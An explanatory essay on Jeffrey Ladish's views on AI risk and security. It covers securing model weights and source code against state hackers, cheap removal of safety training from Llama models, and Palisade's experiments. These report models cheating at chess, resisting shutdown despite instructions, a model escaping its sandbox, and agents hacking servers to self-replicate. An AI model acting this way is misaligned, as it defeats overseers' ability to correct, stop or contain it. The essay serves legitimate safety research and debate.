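# Jeffrey Ladish's views on AI risk and security

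## Ladish's background and the 2022 case for protecting AI developers from hackers

Jeffrey Ladish is a computer security specialist and the founder and executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can hack and deceive and whether people can control them. He also argues in public about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. In 2022 he wanted AI developers to protect themselves far better from hackers. By May 2026, when he appeared on *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he believed that only an international agreement could keep people from losing control of AI.

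Ladish studied evolutionary biology and made a career in computer security. His Stanford profile, *Jeffrey Ladish*, also mentions research on the history of nuclear arms races and a post as chief information security officer at Reserve, a cryptocurrency company. He founded a security consultancy, Gordian, and advised Megan Palmer's group at Stanford on technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. He told Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that he spent "a year or two" on biosecurity policy with Palmer. In *About*, Ladish writes that he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, through Gordian. The security team there had two people when he joined and 30 by April 2024.

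Ladish started Palisade because he thought people got lost in abstract arguments about AI. He told Filan it would help them to see a particular system deceive someone, and to see where it failed. Palisade's work is motivated by concern about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems and cannot regain the ability to do so. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that this could happen in two ways. AI systems might run their whole supply chain themselves, from the mines to the chip factories, or they might get people to run it for them. Either way, they would also have to keep people from interfering.

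### The argument

Ladish was still on Anthropic's security team when he wrote *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) with Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI. It is a forum post, though people often call it a paper, and they wrote it on their own behalf rather than their employers'. Most of their readers already took the danger of AI seriously, so they say little to defend that first premise.

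That premise concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ladish and Heim thought AGI was the technology most likely to cause human extinction, with biotechnology some way behind. They also thought that AGI, if it went well, could permanently end the danger from other technologies. They wrote that experts disagree about how to reach AGI safely but tend to agree that whoever builds it should be extremely cautious in developing, testing and releasing it.

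Even if one developer is that cautious, its rivals have strong reasons to steal its work, and whoever steals it may be less cautious. Thieves might take source code, the programs a developer uses to train its models, or model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. Ladish and Heim expected the most dangerous thieves to be state actors, hacking groups that work for governments.

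They concluded that good security would lower the risk of extinction by keeping AGI out of the hands of people who would handle it carelessly and by easing the competitive pressure on the leading developers. They did not explain how it would ease that pressure. Presumably a company that expects its secrets to be stolen cannot count on keeping a lead, and so has less reason to use that lead for testing.

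Ladish and Heim thought that protecting an AI developer from hackers would take an extraordinary effort. One reason was the developer's very large attack surface, the sum of the places where an intruder might get in. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each of whom had a laptop and needed some access to the models. The attack surface also included rented cloud computers, systems for cleaning data and for training, and an interface for outside customers. The Linux kernel, one component among many, has over 20 million lines of code. A browser plugin or a compromised antivirus program could steal source code. Staff are usually the weakest part, because an attacker can trick them into giving up a password or talk a help desk into resetting one.

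Ladish and Heim also wrote that most attempts to secure systems this complex had failed, even when a great deal was at stake, and they gave the Manhattan Project as an example. They expected the attackers to be the best in the world. They called keeping ordinary criminals out of an AI project "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult", but thought keeping out a government would be harder.

Several governments were already acting as if AI would improve their drones, submarine detection and hacking tools, which gave them a motive to hack AI developers. AI companies had also raised $216.6 billion in investment, which made them worth stealing from for commercial reasons alone. Ladish and Heim worried most that a government might come to see AGI itself as a strategic prize, as governments once saw the atomic bomb, and fear that a rival would get it first. Intelligence agencies could already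 read published arguments for this view. Ladish and Heim added that a state's decision to pursue AGI depends on whether it believes AGI has strategic value, whether or not it is right.

As evidence that states steal technology on this scale, they cited Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and took designs. The example is good evidence that states are willing to steal, but it doesn't show whether the theft of AI research would change who builds AGI or when.

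Hackers would also target companies that supply AI developers with chips or software. Breaking into a supplier can give them access to its customers' systems, and the supplier's own designs are valuable, especially to a country that can't buy the product because of export bans. Ladish and Heim also named AI governance researchers as targets, since a government might think these researchers knew something about systems still in development.

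### Pegasus and Lapsus$

Pegasus is spyware from the NSO Group, an Israeli company that says it sells only to governments. It could take over an iPhone without the owner touching anything. Ladish explained the method to Filan. The attackers sent a message containing a PDF disguised as a GIF image, which the phone opened with a flawed software library for reading PDFs. By repeating one elementary operation on pixels many times, they could build a way to run their own code and then take over the whole phone. They could then delete the message. Ladish had read the analysis by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, and could follow it, but still found it "kind of magic".

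Governments used Pegasus against human rights activists, and Ladish and Heim also mention a connection to the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Agencies in dozens of countries had Pegasus by 2022, and nothing would stop them from using it against people who worked on AI. Ladish said in 2024 that if a researcher kept source code on an iPhone, an NSO customer who had the phone number could get the code within minutes or hours.

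The high price of these attacks protects most people from them. Each attack depends on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not repaired. Ladish guessed in 2024 that a zero-day for the Chrome browser might cost a million dollars, and each use risks revealing the flaw. Governments therefore choose their targets carefully, and an AI developer is the sort they would pick. The price is also falling. In 2026 Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could find such flaws with little human help. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair them, and he did not claim to know which side would gain more.

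The Lapsus$ attacks were much cruder. In 2022 this criminal group broke into Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI runs on, and stole employee records and information on how to make graphics cards. It also stole source code from Microsoft. The group seems to have relied heavily on social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of machines, and it often targeted employees' personal accounts to get the second code that a company login requires. Early signs suggested that its members were teenagers. Ladish and Heim feared that Nvidia's designs could help less careful competitors build better chips. Ladish later pointed out that the group succeeded even though it was far less capable than most state actors.

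The Nvidia theft is weaker evidence for the need for an *extraordinary* effort than it may appear, because by Ladish and Heim's own account, good ordinary practice could have softened the attack or at least made it much more expensive. Much of their practical advice is also ordinary, such as keeping devices up to date, encrypting messages, using strong multi-factor login, training staff and checking their backgrounds. They wanted developers to start at once because security is hard to add to a system later. Pegasus is stronger evidence that an extraordinary effort is needed, because staff training can't stop an attack that requires no action from the victim.

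### The security mindset

Ladish and Heim thought AI researchers could also learn a habit of thought that security people call the security mindset. Engineers normally ask how to make something work, while people with the security mindset ask how an intelligent opponent would make it fail, and look for weaknesses in the design even when they can't see how to exploit them. Ladish and Heim took the idea from two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

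Ladish and Heim gave two examples of researchers who lack it. One is unsure what a code-writing model can do, puts it in a Docker container (software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer), and considers the problem solved. The other uses a tool that reads a model's internal workings, finds that the model states things it internally represents as false, and uses the tool's readings to train the falsehoods away. Ladish and Heim do not explain the mistake. Training rewards whatever the tool does not flag, so it rewards a lie the tool cannot detect as much as the truth. The researcher may end up with a dishonest model and a useless tool.

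Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, needs the security mindset more than other engineering does because of how AI systems are trained. Training searches an enormous space of possible behaviours for those that score well, and it will find odd ones that nobody pictured, which is close to searching for flaws in the system's own design. Ladish and Heim expected the builders of AGI to have a poor grasp of what their systems were optimising for, and thought that alignment would probably fail unless developers seriously applied the security mindset.

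Both examples remain relevant. In 2026 Mythos, apparently on instruction, broke out of the walled-off environment where Anthropic was running it and emailed one of the company's researchers. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that it had found vulnerabilities in the virtualisation software. On the same episode the host, Nathan Labenz, said AI companies now rely heavily on reading their models' written reasoning and try to avoid putting training pressure on it. This is the same caution applied to a different way of inspecting a model.

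### Objections and replies

In the comments, one reader doubted that theft mattered much, because so little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another argued that there was little to steal, since companies published their methods and outsiders had already built open versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Ladish answered that norms were shifting. OpenAI had at first held back the weights of GPT-2, an earlier model, and he expected companies to publish less as their systems grew more powerful, though he thought many were still "pretty irresponsible" about what they published.

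So the 2022 argument rested partly on a prediction that AI developers would keep their methods secret, since a rival gains little from theft while the methods are public. That prediction looks sound. In 2024 Ladish pointed out to Filan that competitors had taken a long time to match GPT-4, although he thought they had the computing power. If part of the reason was engineering knowledge that OpenAI had kept to itself, rivals could by then have gained from stealing it.

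Espionage might do some good. A developer that thinks a rival is close behind will be tempted to cut corners, and learning that the rival is far behind would remove that temptation. Spies could also check, imperfectly, whether countries were keeping to a treaty. The reader who raised this still expected better security to help on balance, which seems right. Spies could just as well find that the rival is close, and an intruder who can read progress reports may also be able to copy the code.

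A harder objection concerned cost and speed. A reader with experience at two of the largest technology companies described what real security against governments would take: hardware the developer designs and makes itself, software mathematically proven correct, and a rule that no change goes through unless the people approving it outnumber the spies one could expect on the staff. These measures are slow and expensive, and if only careful developers adopt them, careless ones pull ahead. Ladish has never really disputed that such security is a burden. He told Filan that the necessary controls make it very difficult to get work done, and that star researchers who can choose their employer probably do not want to move to a secure site in the desert.

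The most fundamental objection is that the effort may fail. One reader thought developers could harden themselves against most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code, because there are too many routes, from bribed insiders to tampered supplies. In this reader's view, governments would have to restrain one another by other means, such as treaties or mutual deterrence. Ladish replied that this was an open question. He called securing AGI an "untested hypothesis" and thought it worth testing, because if it is false "that cuts off a lot of potential alignment strategies". Many of those strategies assume that a careful developer can keep a dangerous system, or the knowledge of how to build one, secure while working out how to make it safe. He conceded to another sceptic that an ordinary small or medium-sized company could not keep out a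 major power.

The reply is honest, but the hypothesis is hard to test. A company that has seen no sign of foreign hackers may have good defences, may not have attracted a serious attempt, or may already have hackers in its systems. Ladish had this problem at Anthropic, where he put controls in place but had no way of knowing whether they worked. He also compared leaked records of the US National Security Agency's targets with what those targets had disclosed at the time, and found that many had never known they had been targeted.

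He also came to think that the reader was right to single out source code. It is a small amount of data that many employees need to handle, whereas weights make a huge file that few people need to touch, so a developer can protect them by capping how much data leaves the building. He told Filan that losing source code is plausibly more dangerous, because a thief can use it to train something more powerful than the original and choose not to be careful. Filan replied that source code is useless without a lot of computing power, while stolen weights are ready to run. The need for computing power limits the danger from criminals more than from a large state.

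Even so, Ladish was more hopeful in 2024 than the word "hypothesis" suggests. He said that nobody knows whether alignment is solvable, but that security needs no new science. His "pretty wild guess" was that Google's best security people could already supply about 70 per cent of what was needed, and that the rest was a familiar kind of research. He thought the incentive was lacking, because OpenAI could have its weights stolen and still be a very successful company. It therefore had stronger reasons to build its next model than to protect its latest one.

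## Stolen and openly released models: the arguments of 2023 and 2024

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or legally downloaded, can remove the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Ladish's arguments of 2023 and 2024 about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and about stolen models start from this claim. Palisade tested the claim in 2023 on Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models.

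### Removing the safety training

A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen users' requests and the model's responses. Once it releases the weights, it loses that control, and safety training is the only safeguard left. Meta had hired more than 350 people for one stage of Llama 2's safety training.

Ladish and his co-authors spent less than $200 removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights (*BadLlama*; Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023). They estimated that Meta had spent about $550,000 on computing to train the same model. The original model refused 99.03 per cent of 520 harmful instructions, while the altered model refused 2.11 per cent. The two performed similarly on tests of general ability, though the altered model did slightly worse on most of them.

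*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports the same result for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, again for under $200. LoRA is a cheap way of retraining a model. Of 783 harmful questions the team wrote with GPT-4's help, the original model refused 744 and the altered model refused 5. The altered model's scores on two general tests rose very slightly. Both teams kept their altered models private.

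Removing safeguards soon became even cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing them from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's next family of models, in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Other people have published the kind of model that Ladish's teams held back. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) found about 7,000 models online that people had deliberately retrained to remove all safeguards.

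A model that rarely refuses may still give useless answers. One evaluator rated the altered 13-billion-weight model's answers between moderately and very helpful, but that rating reflects how the answers read, and a plausible recipe may not work. Ladish told Filan that the altered model would answer anything but was "just not that smart".

He had expected the experiments to succeed, and thought most AI researchers would have too. When people showed the work to congressional and White House staff, some already understood it, but others were surprised to learn that anyone could remove the safeguards, let alone so cheaply.

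Ladish also thought this had a bearing on AGI, because safety training must be shallow if it is this easy to undo. A model learns from the internet how people do all sorts of harmful things, and safety training only teaches it to withhold that knowledge in certain circumstances. As evidence, he said the altered models would answer questions on subjects the retraining hadn't covered. Lermen and colleagues saw some of this with requests about copyrighted material.

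Filan objected that if refusing is such a simple habit, a few examples should be enough to teach it, yet Meta had needed a huge effort. Ladish suggested that the habit is shallow but has to cover a very wide range of inputs, so a model that has learned to refuse a question in English may still answer it in Swahili. He admitted that he didn't really understand what was going on.

Ladish concluded that this kind of training would not be enough to align an AGI. The experiments support only part of that conclusion, by showing that someone who sets out to undo safety training can do it. An AGI might be dangerous even if nobody tampered with it, and refusal rates after tampering are weak evidence of whether the training would otherwise hold. The experiments are more relevant to another case he described, in which a careful developer builds a well-behaved system and a rival steals it. The rival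 would have a good reason to remove the safeguards, because they would probably make the system less powerful and a rival that had to steal its model is already behind.

### Should developers release weights?

In September 2023 the US Senate held a closed meeting with technology executives and their critics. According to the Press Herald, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his team had stripped Llama 2's safeguards in a few hours for $800, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Ladish says Harris meant the Palisade work, although the cost reported in the papers was under $200.

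Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made Zuckerberg's objection more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked about marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. To measure it, a researcher has to say who the attacker is, how much of the harm already happens, what defences exist and how easily people could build new ones. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked left out part of this.

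The test does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models make these images much easier for non-experts to produce and users can easily get round any safeguards.

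Ladish accepted the test for misuse, telling Filan that if something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds with Llama, the difference doesn't matter. He wanted trials that compared people who had a model with people who had only the usual resources. He expected AI to help hackers before bioterrorists, because hacking depends entirely on knowledge, attempts are easy to make, and criminals already make money from it. Few people want to commit biological attacks, though a model might multiply the number who are able to.

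He objected to stopping there. He praised a recent Stanford paper on marginal risk, probably this one, though he didn't name it (several of its authors are at Stanford). But he complained that it left out "the most important part", which is that if developers keep releasing more powerful models, someone may eventually build AGI on top of one, or learn from it how to build AGI. Kapoor and colleagues mention AI takeover only in a footnote, where they call such scenarios speculative and set them aside.

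Ladish admitted that he didn't know how to bring AGI into the debate. One would first have to explain why the leading companies, with their better models, had not reached AGI before the people using released ones. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* turns this into an objection. The best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the leading companies learn to make AI safe, they will have six months to warn everyone and prepare before an open model becomes as dangerous as theirs. If they don't, their own models will become dangerous before the open ones do.

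A six-month lead is enough only if the preparations take less than six months. Ladish told Filan that making powerful systems safe might take a long time, during which a careful developer would have very capable models but deliberately not improve them. If open developers carried on, they would catch up within months of the careful developer stopping. The size of the lead therefore matters less than how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows.

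Open weights also have considerable benefits. They let hospitals use a model without sending patient records to an outside company, let researchers study how models work, and stop a few developers from deciding for everyone what a model may say. Ladish and his co-authors acknowledged the value to research. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is fair about innovation but less so about safety. Users of open-source software want repairs for its flaws and install them, but someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and the developer can't take the old copy back.

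Ladish's position on what to do about this is less clear. In *unRLHF*, a note on the same experiments, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) presented the result as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". The two papers made the weaker recommendation that developers assess, before releasing a model, what people could do with it after retraining it.

OpenAI later did much the same. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it did not pose "substantially" greater danger, and released it. Hundreds of stripped versions followed. So the check is practical, but the developer that wants to release the model also decides whether it has passed.

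In May 2026 Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that even open-weight models were "getting very good at hacking". Palisade had already shown that some could copy themselves from server to server by exploiting known flaws. This weakens the reassuring part of Kapoor and colleagues' findings, which assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. They had also said that the risk would change as models improved.

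Safeguards have not kept up. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that larger Llama 3 models had more dangerous abilities than smaller ones once their safeguards were removed. Casper reported that choosing training data more carefully makes a model about ten times harder to tamper with, though a determined person can still do it. In 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* judged that people could probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model.

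### The 2024 talk on theft

Keeping the weights private avoids these problems only until somebody steals them. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argued that companies could not stop the most capable states from stealing them. He measured the companies against a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which grades security by the attackers it can keep out.

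| Security Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as most ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| 3 | Skilled groups with some resources but no government behind them, such as Lapsus$ |
| 4 | Less capable states, or a top state that has more important targets |
| 5 | The most capable states when they badly want what the company has |

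Ladish thought AI companies needed Level 5 because the top states would eventually make them a priority. His "informed guess" was that most were between Levels 2 and 3. Two months later, he told Filan that he couldn't confidently name any organisation at Level 5, even among defence companies and intelligence agencies.

A determined top state can steal even very expensive technology. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the designs and other intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft. Because so many companies worked on the F-35, the hackers could start with the less secure ones and work their way into others.

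In the other case, Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps files on US government employees. Applicants for a security clearance have to tell the government about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, and this information could be used to blackmail them. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, but China could still identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because they were missing from the stolen files. The United States had to bring a number of them home.

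These cases show that a strong motive to protect something is not enough to keep it secure, but they can't show how often defences succeed, because Ladish picked cases where they failed. An AI company is probably in a worse position than the makers of the F-35. China still needed factories and years of engineering to use the stolen plans, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can start running it almost at once.

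RAND had suggested that some of the research needed for Level 5 might take up to five years. Ladish said he didn't know enough to judge that estimate and hoped it was wrong. He guessed that Level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent so much would fall behind rivals that didn't, and even if several companies did it, a thief could steal from one that hadn't. He thought commercial motives might lead companies to reach Level 3, or some of them Level 4, but no further. He also said he expected states had already stolen model weights or other important secrets, and that this was not yet a catastrophe only because the models were not dangerous enough.

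### Source code and undetected theft

RAND's report was about weights, but Ladish worried more about source code, which is easier to steal and could do more harm. Stolen weights give a thief today's model but little help in training the next one. The difference would matter most if a careful developer had stopped at a certain level of capability in order to work on safety, because a thief with the code could continue past that level.

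Ladish pointed to a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to protect the weights by capping outgoing data. He imagined a physical control on the cable that never lets more than a fixed amount through. A limit low enough to make copying the weights very slow might do nothing to protect the source code.

A company may also never find out that a state has stolen from it. Ladish contrasted security with reliability engineering, where a team can see day to day whether its service is running. He felt he understood what ransomware gangs could do, because they want to be paid and so announce themselves. A state usually wants to stay hidden. If its hackers gain the highest level of control over a computer, they can switch off the software meant to detect them.

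Organisations usually test their defences by paying hackers to attack them. Ladish thought this could not test Level 5 defences, because top states are better than the best hackers for hire and can do things that would be illegal for a contractor, such as planting spies among the staff or tampering with a supplier's software.

### Partnership with government

This was one of his main reasons for wanting the government involved. He thought it had the best attackers, who could test whether a company's defences were good enough. It could also provide armed guards to stop an intruder from walking out with the hard drives, and vet staff more thoroughly than employment law allows a company to. It could make every developer pay for security, so that no developer was at a disadvantage for doing so.

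But he did not want to leave the job to the government alone. Hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI. The best defenders mostly work for technology companies, which pay more and have less bureaucracy, and AI companies understand the systems they are protecting. He proposed a public-private partnership, but said he had no clear plan for one. It might mean the government securing the data centres, or even some degree of nationalisation.

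Ladish saw a danger that a government could end up with a monopoly on one of the most powerful technologies ever made. He said governments have often abused such power, so the partnership would need ways to hold this one to account, but he didn't say what they would be. He also argued that fewer AI projects would be easier to protect, since each one gives attackers another way in. That is true, but concentrating the work in a few projects also makes a monopoly more likely, and a single theft would then take more. Ladish accepted the risk because he saw no other way to reach Level 5.

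### What has happened since

In April 2024 Ladish expected Anthropic to reach RAND's Level 3 by the end of the year. In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had put in place more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's safety levels are separate from RAND's, but RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, so his forecast was about right, if a little early. The controls included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a major state that specifically targeted it. If RAND's five-year estimate was good, a company that started serious work in 2024 might not reach Level 5 until 2029.

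## Loss of control: experiments and arguments of 2025 and 2026

Even perfect security would not help a developer if its own model acted against it. Four Palisade experiments from 2025 and 2026 address this danger, and Ladish explained the thinking behind them on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026.

### How training could lead to loss of control

Early language models learned mainly by imitating human text. With o1, OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Soon after o1 came out, Ladish and his team told staff in Congress and the administration that this method would produce AI agents that could hack largely on their own.

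The method also rewards models for finishing tasks. A model that stops at an obstacle scores nothing, while one that gets around it usually receives full marks, regardless of how it did so. Ladish thinks this has given some models a task-completion drive, a tendency to put finishing the task above following instructions. Developers want models to finish tasks, but they didn't choose to have them prioritize this over instructions.

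He expects the problem to grow as tasks get longer. In May 2026 he put the models' time horizon at roughly 12 to 24 hours, too short to steer events in the wider world. Companies want agents that can run a business or a political campaign, and Ladish argues that such agents must have lasting goals. Training would favour whichever goals led to high scores. A model might end up with a lasting drive to do well at mathematics and programming, which are easy to score, and no concern for people. If such systems gained most of the world's power and resources, humans might get "shunted off to the side" while the systems did excellent science.

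Developers would struggle to notice the mistake in time. They can find out in seconds whether a program runs, but no test during training can show whether an AI system's plans will be good for humanity over 20 or 50 years.

Competition could make models more deceptive too. Ladish compares them to orchids whose flowers look like a bee or a wasp. The insect tries to mate with the flower, carries off pollen and gets nothing in return. The orchid has no mind, but its deception evolved because it worked. Ladish expects training that has agents negotiate or make money against one another to favor deception in the same way, unless developers find a way to reward honesty. Labenz mentioned that recent Claude models had already been described as "ruthless" in Vending-Bench, a simulated business.

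An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without any claim about training. A system can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what AI systems will value and how strongly. Ladish's account includes such a premise, that training will give too much weight to finishing the task, and experiments can at least partly test it.

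### The chess and shutdown experiments

The first sign came from a 2025 experiment in which Ladish and three colleagues set models against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cheated in a substantial share of games when they were losing. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after a hint that normal play would fail. This fits Ladish's account, but the reasoning models were also more capable, which alone might explain the difference.

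Palisade first announced its shutdown results in a Twitter thread. It gave a fuller account in July 2025 in the post *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, followed by a paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, including Ladish. Palisade gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down when it requested the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or it could interfere.

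Palisade's paper covers thirteen models. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, reports that Palisade ran each condition 1,000 times. When Palisade's instructions didn't mention shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since Palisade had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown mattered more.

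Ladish was surprised by the results when Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Placed in the user's message, the instruction cut resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. A clearer version, which covered the case where shutdown would interrupt the task, reduced Grok 4's resistance only to 67 per cent. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when Palisade stated that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

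OpenAI's models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade put the instruction to allow it in the app developer's standing instructions rather than in the user's message, even though OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority. With the instruction placed there, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of runs. BlueDot repeated the test 100 times and got about 15 per cent, which is reasonably consistent given the smaller number of runs.

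Thorstad gives several reasons not to draw large conclusions from this. Palisade studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and he thinks the problem was largely with Grok 4. His objection about the task is fair, but the one about Grok 4 is too strong, because it overlooks the o4-mini result and an earlier one in the July 2025 post, where OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of tests despite being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. But according to the same post, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't always produce shutdown resistance, and Ladish's account doesn't yet explain why only some models resist.

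Palisade later put a language model in charge of a robot dog with a shutdown button. The model sometimes interfered with the shutdown there too. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that the robot only made the earlier result "more visceral". He said nobody was going to lose control of a model like this, because its developer could always cut it off.

### The dispute with Neel Nanda

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda work at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), they considered two explanations. The models might have a survival drive, or Palisade might have given them conflicting instructions without making clear which took priority. They built their own version of the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition.

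| What the model was told | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow shutdown if a notice came | 84% |
| That shutdown outranked every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

These figures make Gemini look worse than Palisade's would, because the DeepMind team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They did not claim their wording would work everywhere.

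Ladish replied that the DeepMind team had left out Palisade's own hypothesis. The team started work when Palisade had published only the Twitter thread, so they tested for a survival drive that Palisade had never thought was the main cause. Ladish also said Palisade had tried the critics' exact prompts on all its models and some still resisted some of the time, though on the podcast he didn't say which models or how often. Both sides could be right about this, since the critics tested three models and Palisade tested more. BlueDot's replication found no resistance with wording modelled on the critics' prompts, but only on o4-mini.

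The data are fairly good evidence against a strong survival drive. A model with such a drive should resist when it learns that a newer model will replace it, and should still resist once its task is done, but none of the three models did. One of Palisade's results is evidence for such a drive, because resistance rose when Palisade warned models that they would "never run again". But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction. When a reader of the July post then rewrote the instructions as a scoring scheme that gave points for allowing shutdown, the same warning made no appreciable difference. Ladish says that he and Nanda now agree that something like a task-completion drive is a substantial cause, and that a wish to survive is not.

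It is much harder to tell a task-completion drive from confusion about instructions, because either one would lead a model to resist when shutdown interrupts its task, resist less as the instructions get clearer, and comply once the task is over. Ladish thinks the key question is whether the model understands the instruction and overrides it, and he believes it usually does.

The evidence favours confusion as the explanation for Gemini's behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could read its written reasoning. In 89 per cent of the runs where it had advance warning and still failed to comply, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of them compared this to an escape room, where a voice warning that taking the key will end the game might well be part of the game. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' reasoning, so Palisade had to ask the models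 afterwards what they had done. Some repeated the instruction correctly and then wrote that they had done the opposite, which supports Ladish's view. Others misreported the instruction, and Palisade warned that such explanations are often unreliable. It is therefore still unclear whether confusion explains o3's behaviour. One reader of the DeepMind post suggested giving a model a drive through extra training, then testing whether it resists shutdown when nobody has asked it to do anything else. That test would remove the conflict between instructions.

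The two sides also disagree about how much the answer matters. Rajamanoharan and Nanda regard the behaviour as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model is pursuing anything harmful. In the comments, one of them argued that much of the difficulty of alignment goes away if developers can write in plain English that shutdown always comes first, and models obey. A critic answered that such instructions block one bad behaviour at a time and leave the reasoning behind it in place. Ladish takes a similar view. He said that people will naturally tell models to maximise revenue, and that a model isn't robustly aligned if it behaves well only until somebody uses the wrong words. Current results give the DeepMind view some support, because the DeepMind team's wording ended resistance in all three models it tested, and Palisade's strongest wording cut Grok 4's resistance to 2 per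 cent. But plainer instructions to allow shutdown often failed, and none of these results can show whether the strongest wording will work on models trained for much longer tasks.

Ladish concedes that researchers who search long enough can find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard they looked. He says Palisade found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt. He also accepts that finding a behaviour is far from knowing why it happens.

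### Self-replication and rogue systems

In July 2025 Palisade wrote that current models posed "no significant threat" to human control. It said this would change once AI agents could copy themselves on their own and carry out long-term plans. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade study co-authored by Ladish, tested the first of these abilities.

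The team told models to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. Several open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, while closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had to copy Qwen because they have no access to their own weights. In runs where the model didn't refuse, the best Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each succeeded 33 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Counting refusals makes the success rate much lower for some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only about 15 per cent of all its runs.

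In a separate trial, the same Qwen model spread from one machine to three others across three continents in under three hours, after a single prompt. Models had improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had succeeded in none.

The test was easy in several ways. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would use. The researchers also told the model which server to attack and supplied machines with the powerful chips that AI models need. Most computers on the internet lack these chips, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

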